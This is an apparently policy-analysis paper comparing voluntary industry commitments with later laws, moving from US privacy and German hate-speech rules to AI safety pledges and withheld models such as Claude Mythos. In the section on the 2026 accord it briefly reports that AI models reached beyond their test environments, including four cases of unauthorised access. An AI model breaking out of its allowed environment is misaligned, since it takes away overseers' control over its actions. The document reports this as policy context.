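The share of sites that disclosed something about privacy had risen from 14% to 88% in two years, although the FTC drew the two samples differently. The commissioners also looked at what the disclosures covered. One of them, Thomas Leary, warned in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that a site's mere mention of privacy might make people think they were well protected. If he was right, a weak promise could lower demand for a law by misleading people about how well they were protected.

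In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to issue a report asking Congress to require consumer websites to follow the four principles. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called this an "unwarranted reversal" of the agency's earlier acceptance of self-regulation. FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* reported that at a Senate hearing three days after the report came out, most committee members seemed interested in at least setting standards for privacy notices.

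Congress had still not acted when President Bush appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, in 2001. That October, Muris announced that no new law was needed, although most people on both sides of the debate expected a vote the following year, according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*. Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) summarised his three reasons: privacy notices were a wasteful way to protect people, data collected offline could do as much harm, and it was unwise to impose costs on a slowing internet economy. He said of the notices that a recent law had forced banks to send, "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices," according to Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001). He planned to enforce existing laws more actively instead, with 50% more resources for privacy.

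Muris did not argue that the industry had kept its promises, so the pledges do not explain why the FTC's request for a law failed. They do explain why the FTC held back that request for two years, and the agency's own words are good evidence of this. The delay may still have mattered. If the FTC had asked in 1998, Congress would have had more than two years to act before the agency's leadership changed. In Egorov and Harstad's model, a regulator who waits can always act later, but in Washington the officials who wanted a law left office. However, Muris's predecessor, Robert Pitofsky, could not get Congress to pass a law in his last year as chairman, and he might have failed earlier too.

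In a spring 2000 survey that the FTC cited, 92% of people in online households said they did not trust online companies to keep their information confidential, and 82% agreed that the government should regulate how those companies used it. Nobody knows what these figures would have been without the seals and privacy policies, but they show that self-regulation can delay a law for two years while most people still want one.

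### A missed promise in Germany

In the summer of 2015, as large numbers of Syrian refugees arrived in Germany, journalists and politicians complained that Facebook was leaving racist posts online after users had reported them. Gorwa recounts in *The Politics of Platform Regulation* that Heiko Maas, the justice minister, then wrote to Facebook, met its head of European policy in September, and set up a task force that also included Google and Twitter. By December the companies had agreed to judge posts by German law, to make reporting easier, and to remove illegal posts within 24 hours of a report. The ministry published these promises in a five-page paper that none of the companies signed.

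Two ministries then paid jugendschutz.net, a German child protection body, to check. In July and August 2016 its staff found 622 posts that broke German criminal law, for example by denying the Holocaust. They first reported each post from an ordinary user's account. If it was still online a week later, they reported it again through the channel YouTube and Twitter offered to accredited organisations, and finally contacted the company's support staff directly. The results are in jugendschutz.net's *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016).

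The 24-hour promise covered most reported illegal posts, and no company kept it in this first test. Maas told reporters that the checks would continue until March and that he would legislate if removal rates stayed so low, according to Fox Business' *Germany*. jugendschutz.net repeated the test with 540 posts in January and February 2017 and published the results under the same title, *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017). The table shows the share of illegal posts that each company deleted or blocked in Germany.

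| | After a user's report, 2016 | After a user's report, 2017 | After all steps, 2016 | After all steps, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 91% | 93% |
| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 82% | 100% |

YouTube improved greatly and was now keeping the promise. Facebook appeared to get worse, but its seven-point drop could be due to chance, since each test covered roughly 200 posts per company. Twitter still ignored almost every ordinary user.

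Maas presented a draft law that March. The version that the governing parties introduced in May, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), begins by describing what the companies had promised. It credits the promises with some early improvement, cites the figures of 39%, 90% and 1%, and concludes that fines were necessary. This opening passage does not mention that the companies had removed 93% to 100% of the posts by the end of the test. The omission is defensible, because ordinary users cannot email a platform's support staff to have posts removed, but the same test could have supported a much more favourable judgement of the companies.

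The law, known as the NetzDG, turned the companies' promise into a legal duty. Large networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days, or face fines of up to €50 million. Gorwa found that the ministry had built much of the draft on the task force's framework, and that its civil servants had learned how the companies moderated posts through nearly two years of talks with them. The draft also went further by requiring companies to find and delete copies of illegal posts and to store deleted posts for prosecutors, but both requirements were dropped after negotiations with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law that the German parliament passed on 30 June 2017 was therefore fairly close to what the companies had already promised, with public reports and penalties added.

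The broken promise was one of several causes. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 had made German politicians worry about false news, a far-right party had done well in state elections, and the governing parties faced a national election the following autumn. A court in Hamburg had also ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Facebook, whose European headquarters were in Ireland. Facebook and the other companies would not tell members of parliament how many German-speaking moderators they employed. Gorwa calls the test crude and unscientific, since jugendschutz.net had no proper sample and no access to the companies' data. The coming national election probably explains the hurry better than the test does. The broken promise gave the government a partly written rule and a justification for it that the companies could hardly dispute.

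YouTube presumably spent money on removing content faster, but it ended up with the same legal duties as Twitter. This fits the answers of the American officials in Malhotra and colleagues' experiment, who were not much reassured unless every company took part. It also leaves companies with a weak incentive to improve voluntarily.

Public demand did play a part in Germany. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the first reports under the NetzDG, lists public pressure among the government's motives. In an early 2018 poll of 500 German social media users, 67% strongly approved of the law, 20% somewhat approved and 5% disapproved. A platform employee told Gorwa that the company had campaigned less aggressively against the law because its own surveys and focus groups showed that people supported it. Strong demand for regulation can thus affect a law by discouraging companies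 from fighting it, an effect that a poll of voters would not show. The 2018 poll was taken after the law took effect, so it can't show whether the broken promises had raised support.

### The same companies in Brussels

In the spring of 2016, the European Commission agreed its own hate speech code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Der Standard's *EU Commission* (2017) reported that the Commission announced great progress in June 2017, after its second round of tests showed that companies were removing 59% of reported hate speech, up from 28% about six months earlier. In the same month, Germany passed a law because largely the same companies had broken a similar promise.

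The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. German ministers compared the removal rates with a threshold and found that two of the three companies had missed it. The Commission compared its figures with the previous round and found an improvement. It had also publicly favoured voluntary codes for speech, while Maas had publicly promised to legislate if the figures stayed low.

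The Commission could have stopped the German law by formally objecting to it. Member states had to notify the Commission of such bills and wait three months, and an objection would have extended the wait past parliament's last session before the election. Commission officials thought the bill had serious problems under EU law. According to Gorwa, they held back partly because they did not want to interfere in an election, and partly because the only alternative they could offer was their own voluntary code. That code resembled the task force that the Germans already thought had failed, and by then voluntary codes were too discredited in Berlin to replace a law.

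### Disinformation and the Digital Services Act

In 2018 platforms and advertisers agreed to an EU code on disinformation, which is false content spread on purpose. The European Commission assessed how the code had worked at first and published guidance in May 2021 on fixing its shortcomings. According to the Commission, the version that 34 signatories presented in June 2022 had numerical indicators of whether each service was keeping its promises, a public website for the results, and more help for researchers who needed data. These changes suggest what the original code had been missing. The new version contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, but each signatory could decide which commitments to accept.

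The companies wrote this version knowing that the EU was about to adopt the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. One aim of the new code was to gain recognition under the act.

Twitter left the code in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. The EU had adopted the DSA the previous year, so Twitter's exit cannot have caused the law. The exit did show what the law added, since Twitter, now called X, could leave the code without legal penalty but could not opt out of the DSA.

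In October 2024, the remaining signatories asked for the code to become part of the DSA framework, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025. X was the only major platform outside the code, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. Since July 2025, independent auditors have had to check every year whether the largest platforms that signed are keeping their commitments. The DSA requires these platforms to reduce risk, and following the whole code may count as an appropriate way to do so.

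This is only partly codification. Germany imposed a promise on every large network, including those that had not made it. The EU left the promise voluntary but attached legal consequences for the companies that make it. The companies asked for this, presumably because regulators and auditors need some standard to judge them by and the companies preferred one they had helped write. Self-restraint that comes too late to prevent a law can still influence how strictly officials apply it. But the Commission has kept some discretion. When it brought the hate speech code into the same framework in January 2025, it specified that following a code would not in itself prove compliance with the DSA, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*.

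Both codes are still in use in 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) records that platforms including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok published their first reports under the new arrangement in March. The disinformation code is still gaining members. QuotaClimat, a French group that works on climate information, joined in October at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). The value of the legal backing depends on enforcement, and the November newsletter from EU DisinfoLab, *Disinfo Update* (2026), describes the Commission's enforcement of the DSA as understaffed.

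The hate speech code has 12 signatories, including X. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) found that the platforms tested in late 2025 reviewed most reports within 24 hours, as they had promised. This promise is easier to keep than the German one, since a company can review a post and leave it online. Companies removed 60.6% of reported content in 2025, compared with about 64% in 2022, according to Electron Libre's *Online hate moderation*, but the Commission warns against comparing the two years because it changed its method. Every tested company except X also disputed a significant share of the reports or classed them as errors, so officials and companies can disagree about what even a published measure means.

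### Why some codes became law

| | What companies had to achieve | Who checked | Who could act on a failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy | Four principles, with no target | The FTC | Congress | Two years' delay, then no law |
| German hate speech | Removal of most reported illegal posts within 24 hours | A body that two ministries paid | A minister whose coalition had a majority | A law with fines |
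| EU hate speech | Review of most reports within 24 hours | The Commission and outside groups | The Commission, which preferred codes | Voluntary, with legal weight since 2025 |
| EU disinformation | Commitments that each signatory chose | Mainly the companies, with yearly audits since 2025 | The Commission | Voluntary, with legal weight since 2025 |

Published figures were not enough to produce a law. The FTC's survey was more systematic than jugendschutz.net's, yet Congress did not act on it. Figures seem to help most when companies have agreed in advance what would count as success, as they had in Germany, where a removal rate of 1% was a failure by the companies' own standard. American websites had made no such agreement, so Swindle and the majority could look at the same survey and disagree about whether self-regulation deserved more time.

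The threat was also less credible in Washington. The FTC let its end-of-1998 deadline pass and gave the industry more time without setting a new date, whereas Maas said he would wait until March 2017 and produced a draft law that month. He could make that threat because he was a minister in a government with a large majority. The FTC could only ask Congress for legislation, and even that depended on who held the majority among its five commissioners.

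Companies that did little weakened every one of these codes. The FTC concluded that industry efforts alone could not ensure that the whole online market would follow its leaders. Nearly half of the most popular sites had a privacy seal, compared with only 8% of the wider sample. In both the United States and Germany, laggards gave officials a reason to say that good conduct by the leading companies was insufficient. Since both countries had laggards, their presence can't explain why only Germany got a law.

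Having an authority that was able and willing to legislate probably mattered most, but four cases are too few to separate its effect from the other differences between them. For example, Germany was approaching an election, and the United States had a new administration and a slowing internet economy. Public demand is unlikely to be the main explanation, because more than 80% of those surveyed in each country supported regulation.

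None of the polls from these episodes tested whether the companies' own efforts had changed public demand for regulation. That would take a survey experiment about a platform's moderation or a body such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on posts.

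## Voluntary AI commitments and the laws that did or did not follow

Most of the promises AI companies have made contain no number to check their conduct against, whereas German officials could compare how fast Twitter removed illegal posts with the deadline it had agreed to. The main AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 also gave no outsider the job of checking. Even so, two American states have written part of what the companies promised into law, while Congress has passed nothing comparable.

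### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July 2023 pledges to the White House. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, tell the public what their models could and could not do, and protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) They also promised to reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-made content, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as disease. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

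The 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tried to measure compliance by scoring companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments. It covered 16 companies, including Apple, which had joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

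A company scored zero here if it had published no evidence of protecting its model weights. It may still have protected them, since there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed anything, because a company earned credit even for a practice it would have adopted without any pledge. King and Lenox faced the same difficulty with chemical plants. The study does show that, for about half of the promises, a member of the public could not have confirmed that the companies were keeping their word.

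President Biden made part of the pledges compulsory within months. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress had not passed anything to replace it.

The next large set of promises was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies came from a wider range of countries than the signers of any White House pledge, and included Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

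As written, this commitment goes much further than testing a model and reporting the result, but each company set its own limit, and no outside body could rule that a model had exceeded it. The deadline was the only part anyone could check, and some signatories missed it.

### The accord of September 2026

The six companies' agreement with Trump is formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term he ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems. Second, an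 internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

The part about break-ins addressed incidents the public had just heard about. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access.

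The accord's external audit goes further than the earlier pledges, but it has the same limitation as certification under Responsible Care, since a company can have working controls that are not strict enough. The audit reports also go to the company's own directors, so a company that failed might be able to keep the failure to itself. German ministers could use jugendschutz.net's figures against Facebook because those figures were public.

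Trump's phrase "morally binding" is accurate, since there is no legal penalty for noncompliance. He expected companies to comply for fear of damage to themselves. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, according to Scribner and colleagues. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The text includes the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", but it gives no date or triggering event for doing so.

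Six weeks later, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the countries included France and Canada. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed Trump's accord, did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments.

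| Commitment | Who signed | Main promises | Who checks | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Testing before release, security, public reporting | Nobody | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | A published framework, and no model above the company's own risk limit | Nobody | None |
| White House, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls and a board committee | External auditors whom the companies hire | None |
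| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies, 6 countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared incident warnings | No common inspector | None |

The membership of these lists kept changing, and none covers the whole industry. Malhotra and colleagues found in an experiment that voluntary action reduced officials' support for a law least when only part of an industry took part.

### The Senate bill that failed on the day of the accord

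The accord is an unusually good place to look for forestalling, because a senator tried to pass a mandatory alternative the same day. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to approve the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

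According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

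Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, spoke of the race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or in a closed manner. He also said he shared the safety concerns and was working on his own bill. Roll Call did not report the accord as one of his reasons.

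The timing also makes the accord an unlikely cause. Warner had planned to make his request on 24 September, five days before the signing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). The negotiations most likely to produce a law had also already broken down. On 10 September, Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) expected senators from both parties to introduce a bill as early as the following week. A draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the senators were soon arguing over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). A few hours before the signing on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported that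 the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, both said their committee would do nothing before the election.

For the last two weeks of the talks, senators knew that some kind of industry agreement might be coming, because House Speaker Mike Johnson had announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House. A Republican who disliked the draft could have decided to wait for that agreement, which would fit Egorov and Harstad's model of a firm and a regulator. However, the disagreements were in the news before Johnson's announcement, and Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan deal.

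The failed request is also weak evidence of how many senators wanted a law, because one objection would have stopped Warner's bill even if the other 99 senators had agreed with it. Warner said he hadn't spoken to a single member of either party who thought the Senate should not act.

### Johnson's use of the accord

Johnson comes closest to the kind of legislator described in the theory that voluntary commitments forestall regulation. After the White House meeting, he promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to a bill and talked about the industry's principles and its layers of internal and external review. As Speaker, he largely decides what the House votes on, so a pledge that satisfied him could matter more than one that satisfied millions of voters.

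But he had reached his conclusion before there was an accord to sign. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, at a press conference reported in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also thought that the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated and that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Trump was calling the issue a "hoax" that same week. The accord probably gave both men a better argument for a position they already held. That may still have been useful, since a Speaker who blocks a popular bill would rather have a signed document to point to.

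Other Republicans gave reasons that had little to do with self-restraint. John Barrasso, the party's whip in the Senate, cited the short timetable and other priorities. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with Klobuchar but was unsure whether it would gain support.

The accord did not quiet Democrats' demand for a law. Warner said two days later that he would keep pushing for one. Brian Schatz of Hawaii had asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. On 2 October, Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, described industry leaders as bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won both houses in November.

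Democrats were also pressing the White House about an older voluntary scheme, a framework that would give the government early access to the most capable models. A June 2026 executive order had called for it, but the White House kept its terms secret, and members were still seeking answers a week after the accord (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Even if a secret arrangement improves safety, it can't reassure the public. This one may also not have been voluntary in the ordinary sense. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points out that the government had used export controls in June to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. A company that cooperates after seeing that is restraining itself partly because it fears being forced to.

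### California and New York

California's SB 1047 is the strongest candidate for a state law that voluntary commitments forestalled. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such a model from causing mass casualties or comparable damage, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

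Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. He mentioned the federal AI Safety Institute, which worked with companies by agreement, as an example of evidence-based work, not as a reason to leave the companies alone. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, and OpenAI had argued that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced models. Newsom's message does not rest on the companies' pledges, and lobbying and his own doubts explain the veto well enough without them.

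State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the companies' commitments admirable but said that voluntary promises are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed one year after the veto. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. In the text of the act, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature thus cited both the companies' self-restraint and the gaps in it as reasons for the law.

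The act makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that does not publish a framework, or does not follow the one it has published, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore compel a company to publish its promises, which the FTC could not do with privacy policies. The weakness is that the company still writes most of the framework and can loosen it later if it publishes and explains the change.

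New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's act, and signed it that December. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee developers.

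These two laws are mostly evidence for codification. The Seoul signatories promised frameworks in 2024, and by the end of 2025 two large states required them. But the same events are also compatible with a weak form of forestalling. In both states, legislators passed a bill that would have imposed a safety standard, and the governor would accept only one that mainly required disclosure. The existing frameworks made that compromise easy, because a governor who wanted to sign something could choose a rule that the leading companies had shown to be workable and were mostly following already.

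Whether the pledges weakened the laws depends on what the governors would have done without frameworks to copy. Newsom had already rejected the stronger bill for other reasons, so California would likely have passed a law later or not at all. The frameworks therefore probably led to a modest law there rather than replacing a strict one. New York is harder to judge, because Hochul could also copy California's act by the time she signed.

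### Federal proposals after the accord

By early December Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced models, but the proposed bills had become stricter. In September the broadest bipartisan proposal in the House, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have required companies to publish safety frameworks and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals pending on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

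The bills differ mostly in how much they would require before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

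The accord's signatories agreed to none of this. Under the accord a company hires its own auditor, while the SAFE AI draft would send in government auditors. So the accord did not limit what members of Congress were willing to propose. This is only weak evidence against the idea that voluntary commitments forestall regulation, because sponsors can propose anything, the election had just changed the balance of power, and any bill would still need Trump's signature.

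### A bridge to law or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary commitments disagree about their purpose, and some see them as preparation for a law. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself and what consequences companies should face for breaking the rules, after which Congress "could codify some of them". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

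Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, reasoned the same way about the government's own informal arrangements. He was glad that the administration was already doing some testing of advanced AI, and he wanted a law "so we know that it's going to be done going forward". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited both the steps companies had taken and their safety incidents in support of Warner's bill. For these senators, voluntary action made a law look more practical, which is the feasibility channel that Kim, Macey and Underhill describe.

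Johnson and Trump treat commitments as a substitute for legislation. They argue that companies understand the technology better than officials do, that rules written now will soon be out of date, and that any delay helps China. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The argument about speed has some merit, since the accord asked for external auditors at once, whereas New York's act, signed in December 2025, does not take effect until January 2027.

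The objection to a substitute for regulation is that it lets companies that are racing one another decide how much safety to provide. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing instead. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

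Voluntary commitments meant to precede regulation can also end up replacing it, whatever their makers intended, as the FTC found when it gave websites time to regulate themselves. The 2023 pledges were meant to last until regulation arrived, but they set no date for it, and no federal regulation came. The accord doesn't set a date either. If it had stated that its steps would become law unless every signatory passed an outside audit by, say, July 2027, a legislator could hold the companies to it as Maas held Facebook to its 24-hour commitment.

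### Whether the companies want rules for their own benefit

AI companies have also asked for laws, which the forestalling models do not predict. According to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, and its proposals include writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November and argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied.

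Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the state to write rules that suit its biggest firms. He argues that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models, but that they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses are building (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). If an audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, it would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million.

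The charge is economically plausible, and it matches Denicolò's account of Arco and California's petrol standards. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could give six large firms early influence over the contents of a later law.

Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anybody can download and modify them, so an exemption would leave a gap. Legislators can still choose to exempt small firms. California's main duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so large companies bear the fixed costs and start-ups do not. But this approach is open to Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that a law covering only the biggest developers misses dangerous models elsewhere. A legislature therefore has to burden some small firms or leave some dangerous models uncovered.

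A self-interested motive would not make a rule bad, either. Arco profited from cleaner petrol, but the petrol still polluted less. A company's support for compulsory audits is weak evidence of its sincerity if it has already agreed to pay for an audit. Support for the liability in the SAFE AI draft would be much stronger evidence, because a large developer whose models do serious damage could lose far more from it than a start-up would.

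## Models held back from release and what followed

A company that holds back a finished model immediately gives up sales, which in Denicolò's theory makes the decision more believable than a pledge or a statement of support for a law. AI companies have announced several such decisions since 2019. In 2026 the American government also made companies restrict models, but those restrictions don't count as self-restraint because the companies didn't choose them.

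| Model | Date | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | Release in stages over nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | Access for selected partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | US government | Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Limited release at first |
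| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved |
| Anthropic's next model | November 2026 | Anthropic | Training delayed by at least six weeks |

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write several paragraphs of fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only a small version. It released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and critics have repeated the charge since. No American law on language models followed. Few people outside the field had used a language model, so there was hardly any public demand for regulation that OpenAI's decision could have raised or lowered.

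### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell. Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason in its system card, the document that describes a model and its tests. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, so they could start repairing software before attackers had a similar tool.

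*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page system card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. The company restricted the model while publishing a detailed account of what it could do. Willison, a software developer, thought the restriction was justified.

Officials reacted within weeks. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order on new models that might create security vulnerabilities. Companies would release them only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Hassett also said the administration had "scrambled an all-of-government effort" to test Mythos before its release. In the same week, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre,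 which had only about 30 staff, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether Mythos led to the June executive order

Hassett's comments are unusually direct evidence that withholding a model can increase officials' interest in binding oversight. He was a senior economic adviser in an administration that had spent its first year removing AI safety rules, yet he was now comparing AI models to medicines.

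Mythos was not the only cause. The White House was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models that government bodies use, and one source said the plan predated Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos, a similar alarm might have followed about a month later.

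Officials were also reacting mainly to what the model could do, which Anthropic could have disclosed while selling it. Withholding the model probably made the warning more believable. It also gave officials time to act, including the chance to test the model before release.

The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than drug licensing. Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that it set up a framework for "voluntary" oversight and followed a nearly identical draft that the White House had abruptly postponed in late May. The signed version gave the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's opening section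 attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). David Sacks stressed that the order ruled out a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

The Mythos announcement therefore helped put compulsory testing on the White House's agenda, but the order did not require any. The companies' cooperation may be part of the reason. Axios reported in May that leading labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Officials who disliked regulation and wanted to stay ahead of China also had their own reasons to choose a voluntary scheme.

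### The export-control order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models that used the same underlying system, according to the third-party site mythos.one. Anyone could use Fable 5, which passed risky questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.

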